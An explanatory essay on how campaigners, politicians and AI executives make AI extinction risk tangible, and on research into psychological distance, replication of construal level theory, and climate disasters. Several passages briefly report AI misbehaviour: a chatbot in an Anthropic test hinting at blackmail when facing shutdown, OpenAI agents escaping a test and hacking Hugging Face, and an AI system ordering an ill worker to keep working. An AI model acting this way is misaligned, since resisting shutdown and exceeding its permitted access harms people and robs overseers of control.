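# Making AI risk tangible: job losses, climate disasters and public support for regulation

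## What does it mean to make an AI risk tangible?

Since 2023, many of the scientists and executives who build artificial intelligence have warned that it could lead to catastrophe. Their most serious warnings are about existential risk, the risk of human extinction or of a permanent and drastic loss of humanity's prospects. They most often describe this happening through loss of control, in which people can no longer correct or stop an AI system that acts against their wishes. Nobody has lived through such a catastrophe, and most people have no picture of one. Making the risk tangible means tying it to something they can picture, such as a layoff, a power cut or a story on the evening news. Campaigners, politicians and AI executives all do this now, for different purposes.

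### One claim, four ways to make it concrete

A warning about AI is hard to picture without details. Alexander Wang, the chief AI officer of Meta, wrote in November 2026 that humanity might lose control of a superintelligence, an AI far beyond the best human minds in almost every field. Common Dreams, in *Urgent Calls to Halt AI Race Grow*, quoted Wang's description of a machine "1,000 times smarter and more capable than humans in every field". Readers learn that something enormous may happen, but not what, or to whom. Insiders can also struggle to give details. Jacob Coxon resigned from the AI company Anthropic in September 2026, warning that AI could kill everyone by the end of the decade. When pressed for specifics, Coxon described a new virus or a hacking spree against critical infrastructure. GZERO Media, in *AI will kill us all. Or it won't*, judged the whole argument vague.

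One remedy is to start from a proximate harm, one that is happening now or that people can easily imagine in their own lives. Jobs and children are the usual choices. In September 2026 politicians, union leaders and technology critics met in Washington for the Pro-Human Assembly, a one-day event organised by the Future of Life Institute, an AI safety nonprofit. *'Clear safety rules' needed amid rapid AI advances, says Bernie Sanders* (The National, 2026) describes parents there speaking about a 13-year-old and a 14-year-old who had taken their own lives after long exchanges with chatbots. At the same event, Senator Bernie Sanders promised a bill against superintelligence. A parent in the audience can understand the stories about the teenagers without a theory of machine intelligence, and may then be more willing to listen to Sanders on superintelligence.

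Communicators also compare AI with a danger that people already know. Greg Casar, a Texas congressman, likened the competition between AI developers to the nuclear arms race, and Sanders recalled that Reagan and Gorbachev had reached an arms agreement, as Common Dreams reported in *'End the AI Arms Race,' Casar Says at Pro-Human Assembly* (2026). Yoshua Bengio, one of the most cited living computer scientists, uses the start of the COVID-19 pandemic as his comparison, because governments moved fast once they saw that public safety was at stake (Vesti.bg, *Идва ли COVID моментът за AI?*). Sanders also compares AI to a restaurant that makes its customers sick, which the health department would shut down. The choice of comparison matters because each one suggests its own remedy, such as treaties for an arms race or inspections for a restaurant.

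A real incident can make AI risk tangible without an analogy because it has already happened. *Time Has Run Out for AI Risk Deniers*, in The Nation, based its case for regulation on the summer of 2026, when OpenAI's agents escaped a test and hacked the technology company Hugging Face, and other companies then disclosed break-ins by their own agents. Ajeya Cotra, one of the outside researchers who investigated, doubted that the world would get "such a clear warning shot before it's too late". In this debate, a warning shot is a real AI incident short of catastrophe that people expect to alert the public or governments to larger dangers. People can still dispute what such an incident means. OpenAI insisted that its agents' actions in a later raid on a software code repository were "benign".

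The fourth technique is the vivid scenario. Drew Spartz, who runs a YouTube channel about AI safety, made a video about an Anthropic test in which a chatbot hinted at blackmail when it faced a shutdown. The video flopped. Spartz then replaced "blackmail" in the title with "murder", a detail from deep inside Anthropic's paper, and the video drew 10 million views, according to The Philadelphia Inquirer's *Inside a growing movement warning AI could turn on humanity* (2026). He has since moved on to stories about how a superhuman AI might take over. Each added detail makes such a scenario easier to imagine but less likely to happen exactly as described.

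In practice, speakers mix these techniques. On 2 December 2026, Sanders told the Senate that AI was a national emergency. According to Yeni Şafak's *Sanders calls artificial intelligence 'a national emergency' in Senate speech* and Common Dreams' *Sanders Declares AI a 'National Emergency'* (2026), he talked about the loss of millions of jobs, the wellbeing of children, recent AI-assisted cyberattacks, the restaurant and an unsafe toy, but his "greatest concern" was the future of the human race.

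### Job loss as the goal, or as the way in

Two people can give the same speech about layoffs and want quite different laws. A good deal of confusion about whether "the jobs message works" comes from overlooking this.

Liz Shuler, president of the AFL-CIO, the federation of American unions with nearly 15 million members, is mainly concerned with what AI does to workers. "It is a right now issue," she said in April 2026, in remarks reported in Broadband Breakfast's *AFL-CIO President Calls AI 'Single Biggest Threat to Working People'* (2026). She told of a worker who reported feeling ill, whom an AI system ordered to carry on, and who died. She also described a Goldman Sachs estimate that AI could displace about 7 percent of US workers within ten years as "a group of people the size of Pennsylvania losing their jobs". Unions want limits on surveillance at work, a human decision on hiring and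 firing, and a say for workers before employers bring in AI. Winning these demands would be a success for them even if nobody ever made a superintelligence safer. Shuler told Mueller, in *AFL-CIO skeptical of government AI stake*, that the federation means to "channel that anxiety and fear into results". She gave a flat no when asked about a moratorium on data centres, which some opponents of AI want.

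*From Catastrophic to Concrete* (Trippenbach, Scala and colleagues, 2025) argues that talk of extinction has failed to mobilise the public, and that campaigners should begin with jobs, relationships and mental health. Public pressure over these everyday harms, it argues, would push politicians towards safety testing before release, independent audits, legal liability and protection for whistleblowers. Such rules could also guard against catastrophic dangers, an effect the paper calls "spillover". Two of its four authors work for the Seismic Foundation, a group of marketing veterans who turned to AI safety.

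The argument depends on which rules the pressure produces. A chatbot that harms teenagers can plausibly lead to safety tests, and the people who run them might later test for more serious dangers. But it can just as well lead to an age limit, as Trippenbach and colleagues concede. The rules prompted by job losses seem even less relevant to loss of control. A campaign could win retraining, wage insurance and a tax on AI companies, which would all help people who lose their jobs to AI, but none of these would stop a system that had escaped its developers' control.

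Some politicians have both aims. Casar refused to gamble "your job, your freedom, or your life" on the technology and concluded that Congress must ban superintelligence, a measure that is about losing control rather than losing jobs.

### From the extinction statement to the campaigns of 2026

On 30 May 2023 the Center for AI Safety, an American nonprofit, published a one-sentence statement calling on the world to treat the risk of extinction from AI as "a global priority alongside other societal-scale risks such as pandemics and nuclear war". The signatories included Bengio, the Nobel laureate Geoffrey Hinton, and the heads of three leading laboratories: Sam Altman of OpenAI, Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind and Dario Amodei of Anthropic. CBS News pointed out in *AI could pose "risk of extinction" akin to nuclear war and pandemics* that the statement did not explain how AI would threaten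 humanity.

Attempts to make AI risk tangible relied almost entirely on comparison. In the Center for AI Safety's *AI Extinction Statement Press Release* (2023), its director Dan Hendrycks cited the nuclear scientists who talked about the bomb before it existed, and noted that pandemics "were not on the public's radar before COVID-19". The release also listed malicious use, misinformation and disempowerment as present dangers, but did not mention jobs. That suited the audience of the time. The Philadelphia Inquirer recounts that for about a decade, wealthy donors had spent hundreds of millions of dollars on persuading elite institutions, and very little of that effort went into talking to the public.

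Two years later, one of the signatories made the forecast that brought jobs to the centre of the debate. In May 2025 Amodei told Axios, in *Behind the Curtain* (2025), that AI could eliminate half of entry-level white-collar jobs and raise unemployment to between 10 and 20 percent within one to five years. "The first step is warn," he said. He suggested economic policies: retraining, briefings for Congress, and a "token tax" that would redistribute perhaps 3 percent of the revenue from each use of an AI model. The article also described the blackmail experiment, which Anthropic had disclosed the week before, but none of Amodei's remedies addressed it. He quoted critics' reply, "You're just hyping it up," and recognised that the warning could sound that way coming from someone selling AI.

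Amodei's own account of the danger then changed several times, as Lichtenberg (2026) describes in *Anthropic's head of economics just explained*. In January 2026 Amodei described AI as a general substitute for human labour that might leave a lasting underclass. In May he suggested that if machines did 90 percent of a job, people would expand the remaining 10 percent and become far more productive. By June he was again saying that lasting job loss might be "an intrinsic property of the technology". In July Anthropic's head of economics, Peter McCrory, wrote that he had so far seen no significant effect of AI on the US labour market. The forecast could still be right, but campaigners who present mass job loss as a proximate harm are relying on what was, in mid-2026, mostly a prediction. Stories about chatbots and children do not have this weakness.

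Safety groups, meanwhile, tried to reach a mass audience. ControlAI, a British nonprofit, drew just over 8,000 views in total for the videos on its own YouTube channel in 2025 and 2026, while a single video it paid another creator to make drew 1.6 million. In Berkeley, an eight-week fellowship trained established creators, some of them former climate activists, on condition that 60 percent of what they made concerned AI's effects on society. Jeffrey Ladish, who founded the research group Palisade and spoke to the fellows, opens conversations with strangers in bars and airports by saying "I think we might all die" rather than by talking about jobs. Safety groups therefore don't agree that everyday harms are the best way to introduce people to AI risk.

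The camps became less distinct during 2026. In April the union leaders Shuler, Shawn Fain and Randi Weingarten appeared with Sanders to demand protection for workers, and Weingarten, who leads the American Federation of Teachers, said she wanted people to be in charge of society, "not a robot and not a chatbot" (Futurism, in *Unions Attack AI for Menacing Human Jobs*). By September she was arguing that warnings of rogue AI extinguishing humanity were "no longer the stuff of science fiction", as VitalLaw's *LABOR NEWS—AFT president says 'AI safety must be the priority'* reported. Sanders, who had campaigned against the replacement of workers, made a similar public shift. On 3 September he became the first prominent American politician to call for an outright ban on superintelligence, according to Axios' *Bernie Sanders floats ban on superintelligent AI* (2026). In an essay that month, Amodei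 called for slower development and listed loss of control, cyberattacks, bioterrorism and "serious economic disruption" together, in a passage that Common Dreams quoted in *Facing Up to the Existential Risk of Unaligned AI*.

Some people object to making the abstract claim about extinction more tangible. *We're all going to die, but not from AI*, published in Prospect, presents the objection that extinction talk is the industry's own story, since it flatters the people who build the machines. On this view, journalists should question the framing (the way a presentation makes one aspect of an issue stand out) before they argue about probabilities. Anyone who accepts this objection will see a campaign about jobs as a correction, but will see a campaign that uses jobs to draw attention back to extinction as more of the same.

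### What communicators take from climate change

Climate change is a natural comparison, since experts also predicted it before people could see its effects in the weather. In May 2023 Hinton told Reuters that AI might prove a more urgent threat than climate change, and in the same week he called it an existential risk "close enough that we ought to be working very hard right now" (Fortune, 2023). In *Is AI safety the new climate change?*, Dahlgren argues that a shortage of political will holds back both fields more than a shortage of technical solutions. The Ethics Centre, an Australian organisation, says that forty years of work on climate change produced a scientific panel, the Paris Agreement and binding disclosure rules, while almost nothing comparable exists for loss of control of AI.

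Disasters can make a risk tangible. The founding moment of climate politics in the United States came in June 1988, when the NASA scientist James Hansen told a Senate committee that the greenhouse effect had arrived. According to Common Dreams' *Trump, Nukes, AI, and Civilizational Suicide*, the temperature around Washington was close to 100 degrees Fahrenheit (38 °C) that day. The senators could feel what Hansen was describing. Many people who warn about AI hope for a similar day, or fear that nothing less will be enough. Hinton told the Guardian in November 2026 that an AI "Chernobyl" might come within about a year. According to 444.hu's summary of the interview, *14 hónapon belül várja az első világszintű AI-szabotázsakciót* (2026), he meant a worldwide power cut or a hack that stopped payments for a week. He thought the world would recover and its leaders might come to their senses. He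 compared that summer's rogue AI agents to the smaller accident at Three Mile Island in 1979.

People who have worked for years on climate are less sure that disasters lead to action. In *Notes from the other existential risk*, a climate campaigner observes that neither Hurricane Sandy in 2012 nor the Pakistani floods of 2022 brought change in proportion to the problem. In this account, arguments about daily life persuaded people, while fear and scientific consensus did not. *The myth of AI "warning shots" as cavalry* adds that people may learn nothing from a disaster, because unless they already understand what such an event would mean, they will be confused and blame something else. Researchers use the term "attribution" for judging how far a wider change caused a particular event. Someone has to connect a heatwave to carbon dioxide, or a layoff to AI, and others will dispute the connection.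 *Will there be warning shots?*, a page on the companion site to the book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, advises against waiting for a disaster at all, because any AI disaster that people could survive would almost certainly come from a much weaker system than the one to fear.

Another group is concerned about AI's direct effects on the environment, rather than using the environment as an analogy. AI runs in data centres, which use electricity and water. The bill by Sanders and Representative Alexandria Ocasio-Cortez for a national moratorium on building data centres asks for safeguards so that AI does "not harm our environment", alongside protections for workers and privacy (quoted in Common Dreams). A voter can oppose AI because it damages the environment while finding the idea of losing control of it absurd. Some environmentalists resent the analogy itself. Prideaux (2026), in *THE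 CATASTROPHE WE PREFER TO IMAGINE*, describes friends excited by a meme about a 10 percent chance of AI wiping out humanity, weeks after deadly floods in Nepal that several of them had hardly noticed.

### The chain from message to law

Everyone who tries to make AI risk tangible relies on roughly the same sequence of events. A person sees a message and becomes more concerned. Her concern changes what she wants from government, so she might go from having no opinion on safety tests to supporting them. She then signs a petition, calls her representative or votes differently. Enough people do this that legislators pass a law.

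The links are separate, and any of them can fail. Someone frightened of losing her job may reasonably respond by learning a new skill, without taking any political action. Someone else may favour regulation for years and never mention it to a politician. Legislators may hear from thousands of voters and pass a weak law, or listen to a lobby instead. Not every law needs the whole chain, since officials can act on expert advice without public attention. For anyone whose real aim is to prevent catastrophe, it also matters whether the law covers loss of control. Evidence about one link is weak evidence about the next, and researchers have measured the early links far more often than the late ones, because they can measure concern and preferences with a questionnaire.

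### How researchers measure the effect of a message

The standard tool is the survey experiment. Suppose a researcher recruits 1,000 people and a computer splits them at random into two groups of 500. One group reads a short text about AI and layoffs. The other, the control group, reads something unrelated, such as an article about gardening. Everyone then answers the same question: should the government test powerful AI systems before companies release them? In the control group 300 people say yes, or 60 percent. Among those who read about layoffs 325 do, or 65 percent. The effect is 5 percentage points, which is simply the difference between the two percentages. (It is not "5 percent": relative to the control group, support is about 8 percent higher.)

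Random assignment lets the researcher estimate the text's effect. People who choose to read about layoffs probably differ from people who choose to read about gardening, but a coin toss spreads such differences evenly between the groups, apart from chance variation, which makes the estimate uncertain. With 500 people in each group, the 95 percent confidence interval, roughly the range of true effects that fit the data, runs from −1 to +11 points, so the text might have had no effect. With 2,000 in each group and the same percentages, the interval narrows to between 2 and 8 points.

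Many surveys ask for ratings instead of a yes or no. Say people rate their worry about AI from 0 to 10, and the average is 5.0 in the control group and 5.4 among those who read about layoffs. Whether 0.4 is a lot depends on how widely people's answers vary. If the standard deviation, the usual measure of that spread, is 2 points, the standardised effect size is

d = (5.4 − 5.0) / 2 = 0.2.

Because d has no units, researchers can use it to compare studies that use different scales, such as 5-point and 10-point ones. They conventionally call 0.2 small, 0.5 medium and 0.8 large. If the ratings follow a bell curve, a d of 0.2 means that the average person who read about layoffs is more worried than about 58 percent of the control group, compared with 50 percent if there were no effect. Some papers report g, which is d with a correction for small samples. The correction makes g about 4 percent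 smaller than d for 20 people and makes almost no difference for 1,000.

A message test is different, although reports often confuse the two. In a message test, people rate, rank or react to messages, often without an untreated group for comparison. One example is the Seismic Foundation's test, in which respondents picked the most and least compelling of several messages. Such a test can show that people prefer one message to another, but the preferred message might not change anyone's mind.

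### Concern is not salience

Most people say they are worried about AI when asked. In a YouGov survey that Axios cited in a later *Behind the Curtain* column, 77 percent of Americans were concerned that AI could pose a threat to humanity. But the same column judged that AI was not yet a top-tier issue in the midterm campaigns, where safety and the cost of living dominated.

Both can be true because the questions differ. A person can worry about AI, inflation, crime and the local school all at once. Salience is how important people consider an issue compared with other issues, so only one can rank first. Fox News asked Americans in April 2026 to name the most important issue in their own words, and *The Politics of Jobless Prosperity* calculates that at most 1 percent could have named AI. McGuire, in *The Coming AI Backlash*, noted that AI did not appear in Gallup's tracking poll of important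 issues, and expects that to change once the disruption becomes personal. In June 2025, Trippenbach and colleagues found that people in five countries ranked AI below war, climate change, mental health and unemployment. All these polls predate the incidents of summer 2026, so AI's salience may well have risen since.

The share of voters who put an issue first matters more to a legislator's re-election than the share who worry about it. A legislator can fairly safely ignore a worry that three-quarters of voters share but almost none put first, when an industry is lobbying hard on the other side. This gap between concern and priority also makes experiments harder to interpret. If most people are already concerned, a message can't raise concern much, and a campaign that needs AI to compete with rent and wages at election time has to raise the priority voters give it, which most questions about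 concern don't measure.

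## Does a danger move people more when it feels closer?

The standard advice for a campaign that wants voters to rank AI alongside rent and wages is to make the danger feel closer, by talking about next year instead of 2050 and about the listener's own trade instead of humanity. Climate campaigners have heard the same advice since the 2000s. EP Groningen, a group of environmental psychologists, quotes a communicator who called psychological distance one of "our two biggest barriers to action". People who give this advice usually rely on construal level theory, from social psychology, which has fared badly in recent replications.

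### The theory, and the advice people drew from it

Construal level theory holds that people can directly experience only what is in front of them now and have to imagine everything else. Psychological distance is how far away an imagined thing feels. Yaacov Trope and Nira Liberman, who developed the theory, distinguish four kinds: temporal (when something happens), spatial (where), social (to whom) and hypothetical (how likely it is). A warning that AI might end humanity around 2050 describes an event that is far off in time, uncertain and not about anyone in particular, while a rumour that the insurance office down the road will replace its claims staff in March describes one that is close in all four ways.

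The theory's central claim is that people picture distant things more abstractly. (A "construal" is a mental picture, and its "level" is how abstract it is.) A year before a friend's wedding, someone invited to it thinks about love and well-dressed guests, but the day before, they think about what to wear and how to get there from the hotel. According to the theory, this also affects decisions. In *Construal Level Theory and Psychological Distancing*, Wang, Hurlstone and colleagues give the example of a public protest. People asked to attend one next year consider how much they care about the cause, but if it is tomorrow, they may consider whether the location is convenient.

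Neither claim implies that people do more about things that feel close. In the protest example, closeness could easily keep a committed person at home. Brügger, Morton and Dessai (2016), in *“Proximising” Climate Change Reconsidered*, explain that the advice to campaigners came from survey findings instead. Many people saw climate change as something that happens to strangers in remote places, and people who felt personally at risk were more willing to act, so communication guides recommended stressing local and immediate effects. Brügger and colleagues objected that the theory predicts a change in what people base their decisions on, but no overall rise in their willingness to act.

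They tested this on 80 British psychology students. Half read a text on climate change that mentioned the UK three times, and half read one that referred to the whole planet in the same places. Students who had read about the UK relied more on their fear when they judged the risk and decided what to support, while the others relied more on how sceptical they were about climate change. In a second experiment, the researchers also tried to raise or lower people's fear directly, but the predicted pattern appeared only when they used people's self-reported fear instead. So the more careful reading of the theory has only patchy support too, at least from these two studies.

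### Seventy-eight laboratories try again

In the founding experiment, in 1998, Liberman and Trope gave only 32 people a list of 19 everyday activities, each with a concrete and an abstract description. "Locking a door", for example, could be "putting a key in the lock" or "securing the house". Participants who imagined doing these things next year chose more of the abstract descriptions than those who imagined doing them tomorrow, a large difference by the standards of psychology (d = 0.92). In another part of the experiment, people described activities in their own words. According to *Personal relevance affects the perceived immorality of politically-charged threats*, they more often described moving into an apartment next year as something like "starting a new life", and moving in tomorrow as "packing and moving boxes". In 2006 Kentaro Fujita and colleagues found a similar effect of spatial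 distance (d = 0.55) when 68 students in New York imagined moving to a new apartment 3 miles or 3,000 miles away.

*Effects of Psychological Distance on Mental Abstraction* (Calderon, Mac Giolla and colleagues, 2026) is the largest test of the theory so far. Seventy-eight laboratories recruited 11,775 people, mostly young, in 27 countries and regions. A computer assigned each person to a near or far version of one of four experiments. Two repeated the studies of 1998 and 2006. The team found no suitable original studies to repeat for social distance and likelihood, so they built new experiments around the same questionnaire. A positive number in the table means that people thought more abstractly about the distant version, as the theory predicts.

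| Distance | Near and far versions | Original effect (d) | Effect in the replication (d, with 95% confidence interval) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Temporal | Tomorrow or next year | 0.92 | 0.08 (0.003 to 0.16) |
| Spatial | An apartment just outside one's own city, or in a distant city in the same country | 0.55 | 0.04 (−0.03 to 0.11) |
| Social | Activities of a person like oneself, or unlike | No single original | −0.27 (−0.34 to −0.19) |
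| Likelihood | Helping a friend whose move is 95% or 5% likely | No single original | 0.03 (−0.05 to 0.11) |

Only distance in time had an effect in the predicted direction that was distinguishable from zero, and it was 9 percent as large as the original effect. People who imagined next year picked 9.41 abstract descriptions out of 19 on average, compared with 9.09 for people who imagined tomorrow, a difference of about a third of one answer.

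The result for social distance was most likely an artefact of the questionnaire. People appeared to think more abstractly about those who resembled them, the opposite of what was predicted. But a reviewer had noticed before the study began that abstract descriptions tend to sound nicer ("securing the house" is more flattering than "putting a key in the lock"), and separate groups of raters confirmed this. A 24-year-old British woman in the study might have to describe the actions of Hannah, 26, who shares her interests, or of Paul, 44, who shares none. People gave the nicer descriptions to those who were more like them. Once Calderon and colleagues allowed for how pleasant each description sounded, the effect vanished (d = 0.006).

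Small samples and selective publication may explain why the older literature looked so strong. Half of the earlier experiments on distance and abstraction had 70 participants or fewer. With 35 people in each of two groups, a difference has to reach about d = 0.48 to be statistically significant. If researchers and journals mostly publish significant results, the published effects will be large even if the true effect is small or zero. A 2015 meta-analysis of the published experiments found a medium-sized effect, but when Maier and colleagues reanalysed the same data with a correction for this kind of selection, their estimate was near zero.

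Calderon, Mac Giolla and colleagues (2020) had already failed twice to replicate experiments on likelihood, using 115 and 120 participants where the originals had 20 and 34. At a 2025 research methods conference in Budapest, another team presented SIPS's *Empirical Audit of Construal Level Theory* (2025). They had drawn 20 published studies at random from a pool and repeated each with two and a half times as many people, 6,513 in all. Nineteen failed to replicate, and the average correlation was below 0.10 (a d of about 0.2 at most). The random draw answers the complaint that critics pick the weakest studies to attack.

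The theory still has defenders. A commentary on the 78-laboratory study, *The Effect of Psychological Distance on Level of Construal*, blames the study's weak results on inattentive participants, poor translations and weak or confusing manipulations of distance. It also reports a reanalysis and a new experiment that both show an effect of time. Some of these criticisms are fair. About 17 percent of participants could not correctly say what they had been asked to imagine, and the questionnaire covers only one aspect of abstract thinking, whether people describe an action by its purpose or by its steps. But when Calderon and colleagues left out the people who failed that check, the estimate for time stayed at 0.08. The same questionnaire had also shown a large effect (d = 1.42) in earlier tests when researchers simply asked people to think in abstract or concrete terms. A small effect of time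 on abstraction may well be real, but detecting one of 0.08 reliably would take nearly 5,000 people, and it's hard to see how a campaign could use it.

The 78 laboratories measured abstraction and did not test whether anyone changed their behaviour, which distance could still affect by some other route. The evidence on effects beyond abstraction is also mixed. *Replication of Experiments Evaluating Impact of Psychological Distance on Moral Judgment* describes four large experiments on whether people judge distant acts more harshly or more favourably. The experiments showed no systematic effect of temporal distance but replicated the effect of social distance that the theory's supporters had reported.

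### What happened when climate communicators tried it

Campaigners are advised to make a danger feel near so that people will act on it, and climate researchers have tested whether this works. In *The psychological distance of climate change is overestimated*, van Valkengoed, Steg and Perlaviciute (2023) reviewed polls, surveys and experiments, and concluded that the evidence does not support any step of the reasoning behind this advice.

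In most countries with good polling, the majority already see climate change as near, so the question's premise that the danger feels distant is wrong. *Do we really think climate change is a distant threat?* (Reynolds, 2024) cites some figures from a review. In one poll, 82 percent of European respondents, 76 percent of Americans and 98 percent of Chinese respondents said climate change was affecting their everyday lives. Wording matters a good deal, since only 21 percent in a British poll felt they had already been significantly affected. As early as 1997, 48 percent of Americans told Gallup that global warming was already happening, according to the environmental news site Grist. Grist also traced part of the mistaken idea that people see climate change as distant to a much-cited British paper from 2011. More than half of the people surveyed for it expected effects where they lived, but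 later papers often cite it for the opposite finding.

The review also covered 30 experiments that tested whether making climate change feel closer increased donations, greener habits or support for environmental policy. More than 80 percent of them found no evidence that it did. Yet only 6 percent of the guides that recommend the tactic mentioned that the evidence for it was weak.

A count like this needs some care, because a small experiment that finds no effect doesn't rule out much. *A systematic review of the psychological distance of climate change* (Keller, Marsh and colleagues, 2022) lists 51 experiments, several with fewer than 100 participants. Larger experiments had mixed results. Videos about near rather than distant effects raised concern and strengthened green intentions among 333 Australians, but a local message reduced support in a study of 655 Californians. Among 508 British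 participants, a text made climate change feel much nearer (d = 0.87 for spatial distance), but there was no significant difference in what people intended to do. That result counts especially against the advice to make climate change feel closer, because the text succeeded in doing so.

Bringing a danger closer can also reassure people. When Matto Mildenberger and colleagues showed residents of the San Francisco Bay Area maps of the flooding that sea-level rise would bring to their own neighbourhoods, the residents became less concerned. Many had perhaps imagined something worse than the map showed. An AI campaign that tells people how exposed their own occupation is could likewise reassure plumbers and nurses, who may learn that their jobs are less exposed than they had thought.

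Maiella, La Malva and colleagues (2020) found more support for the idea in *The Psychological Distance and Climate Change*. Across 19 articles, people were generally more inclined to cut their emissions or prepare for a changing climate when they saw it as close and concrete, though some saw it as real and did nothing, and others acted although it seemed remote. The general pattern is probably right as a description of who acts. But several of the studies are surveys, which didn't try to change how distant climate change felt. As Wang and colleagues point out, people who feel far from climate change are also much more likely to doubt that it exists, so "it won't affect me" may be another way of expressing that doubt. Making floods feel closer to such a person won't necessarily remove the doubt, and may provoke a backlash.

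The two reviews disagree less than they seem to. People who feel close to a problem tend to act on it more, though not in every survey, but messages that try to create that feeling rarely lead to action. *When a bleak future comes closer* (2024), one of the exceptions, describes an experiment in which frightening messages did more than hopeful ones to make people recognise the problem and feel involved, but only when the messages were about the near future. However, recognising a problem is an early step towards acting on it, and reading about a fire or a flood is different from living through one.

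There is much less research on AI, though Menon and Zhang have run an experiment that varies how soon people expect it to arrive. In climate polls, some people strongly supported climate policy even though they expected only mild consequences for themselves and severe ones for society. That finding should interest anyone whose main worry about AI is loss of control.

### Four other reasons for starting with jobs

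The case for talking about job losses before extinction rests partly on the idea that a danger moves people more when it feels closer. It also draws on four other ideas about how people judge risks, some of which have much stronger evidence than others.

The best-known explanation is availability, which means that people often judge how common something is by how easily examples come to mind. In 1973 Amos Tversky and Daniel Kahneman read people lists of names in which, say, 19 famous women appeared among 20 less famous men. About four in five listeners wrongly said that the famous group was larger. Another experiment in the same paper, on whether more English words begin with a letter such as K or have it in third place, has held up less well. When Peter Sedlmeier and colleagues tested a wider set of letters in the 1990s, people's errors did not follow the pattern that availability predicts.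 The evidence for risks is fairly good. Thorsten Pachur and colleagues found in 2012 that people's estimates of how many die from a given cause depended on how many cases they could recall among their own family, friends and acquaintances. A person with two laid-off neighbours will therefore probably think layoffs are more common than the statistics show. No one can recall a human extinction, so the same habit should make that risk seem remote. But these findings are about how common people think a harm is, not what they want done about it.

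The second idea is self-reference, the finding that people remember information better when they relate it to themselves. In the standard experiment, people see a list of adjectives and judge whether some describe them and whether others mean the same as another word. Later they recall more of the words they compared with themselves. This is one of the more reliable findings in memory research, and a 1997 meta-analysis by Cynthia Symons and Blair Johnson confirmed it across well over 100 studies. It gives a decent reason to expect that a bookkeeper will remember a message about bookkeepers, but it is less certain that she will agree with it. In a well-known 1981 experiment by Richard Petty and colleagues, students who thought a proposed exam would apply to them weighed the arguments for it more carefully. They were more persuaded than other students by strong arguments and less persuaded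 by weak ones, which suggests that personal relevance can hurt a campaign with weak evidence.

The third claim is that people avoid thinking about death, so talk of extinction drives them away. It usually draws on terror management theory, which holds that people manage their fear of death by pushing it out of mind and clinging to their cultural beliefs. In the classic experiment, participants write about their own death or a neutral topic, such as watching television, and then judge essays that praise or criticise their country. Those who have thought about death are supposed to defend the country more fiercely. Hundreds of published studies had reported such effects, but Richard Klein and colleagues found no significant effect in a test across 21 American laboratories, whether or not the laboratories had followed advice from experts on the theory. Defenders of the theory replied that an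 effect appears in part of the data if stricter exclusions are applied. The experiment tested whether thoughts of death make people defend their beliefs, so the failed replication doesn't settle whether people stop listening to a warning about extinction. It does mean that campaigners can't cite terror management as an established reason to keep quiet about extinction.

The fourth idea, exponential growth bias, has the strongest support but is the worst fit for the jobs message. People underestimate quantities that grow by a constant factor. A quantity that starts at 1 and doubles every month reaches 4,096 after a year, but someone who expects it to keep adding 1 a month, as it did in the first month, would guess 13. Willem Wagenaar and Sabato Sagaria demonstrated the error in the 1970s, and economists have since found it in how people think about savings and loans. In March 2020, Joris Lammers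 and colleagues found that Americans underestimated how fast coronavirus cases were growing, and that correcting the mistake raised support for social distancing. For AI, the equivalent would be to explain how quickly capabilities are improving. A story about a layoff last month doesn't correct the error and may reinforce it, because it leads people to judge AI by what it can do today.

### One victim or a whole state

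Campaigners also prefer one person's story to a statistic. Shuler spoke of the worker whom an AI system ordered to carry on, and parents at the Pro-Human Assembly talked about their children. They were counting on what psychologists call the identifiable victim effect, the tendency to give more to help one named person than to help many anonymous ones. In a 2007 experiment by Deborah Small and colleagues, people who had just earned five dollars gave an average of $2.38 after reading about Rokia, a seven-year-old girl in Mali, and $1.14 after reading figures on hunger in Africa.

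Later studies found a smaller effect. A 2016 meta-analysis by Seyoung Lee and Thomas Feeley put the average correlation at 0.05, which is very small. In 2023 Maximilian Maier and colleagues repeated the Rokia experiment with about 1,000 people and found essentially no difference. Wang and colleagues still report that showing identifiable, relatable people can increase engagement with environmental problems, and a story is easier to put on the evening news than a percentage. But the fact that one sad case once doubled donations in a laboratory is not a reason to expect a similar case to double support for a law.

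### What is left of the advice

Some of what communicators recommend doesn't depend on construal level theory, such as setting specific goals instead of vague ones. Wang and colleagues note that people are more likely to reach a detailed goal than an abstract one, and that intermediate climate targets have helped groups to cooperate. This approach makes the response concrete, rather than the danger. For AI, it would favour "ask your senator to vote for this testing bill" over both "stop extinction" and "save our jobs".

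Ben Newell, a cognitive psychologist, draws a similar lesson in UNSW's *Most people already think climate change is 'here and now'*. He suggests strengthening people's belief that they can act and that their actions will have some effect, and making those actions easier and cheaper. He also admits that he has used psychological distance in talks because it starts conversations. That seems a fair use for it. A local example can get the attention of people who would otherwise ignore the subject, though their attention isn't evidence of support.

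Repeating that "most people think this is far away" may discourage people from acting. Anne van Valkengoed told Grist that people who believe others don't care may do less themselves because they want to fit in. Most Americans already worry about AI, so campaigners might do better to tell people how many others share their worry.

The jobs-first strategy could succeed even if every claim about distance is false, because losing a job and losing control of a superintelligence are different dangers, and people may find one much easier to believe. An experiment on near and far floods compares the same danger at two distances, so it can't show which of the two messages about AI will move people more.

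## Do climate disasters raise support for climate policy?

The experiments on psychological distance used texts, videos and maps to make climate change feel closer. Floods and heatwaves are a better test of whether this raises support for climate policy, because people experience them directly where they live. Researchers have studied how such events affect people's stated opinions, their votes and the laws their governments pass. They have found mostly weak effects on opinion and even weaker effects on law.

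### How a heatwave becomes an argument

In late June 2026, temperatures in much of Western Europe were 5 to 12 °C above the seasonal average. France reported at least 40 deaths, railway tracks expanded in the heat and disrupted trains, and a hospital in Surrey, south of London, limited itself to life-threatening emergencies. *Fossil fuel emissions have rapidly worsened European heatwaves* (2026), which World Weather Attribution published during the heatwave, opens with details like these. The group, an international collaboration of climate scientists, calculated that June days this hot would have been about ten times less likely in 2003 and virtually impossible in 1976. It also said that a rapid phase-out of fossil fuels was critical.

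Campaigners who want to use a disaster need stories from places their audience knows, a number that connects those stories to climate change, and a policy to demand. Choosing familiar years also helps, since many Europeans remember the summers of 1976 and 2003. Others then repeat the result in stronger words. Common Dreams (2026) quoted a UN leader who called the heatwave "the latest price to pay for fossil fuel pollution". Newer research also lets campaigners name companies. *Systematic attribution of heatwaves to the emissions of carbon majors* (Quilcaille, Gudmundsson and colleagues, 2025) linked 213 heatwaves between 2000 and 2023 to the emissions of 180 producers of fossil fuels and cement.

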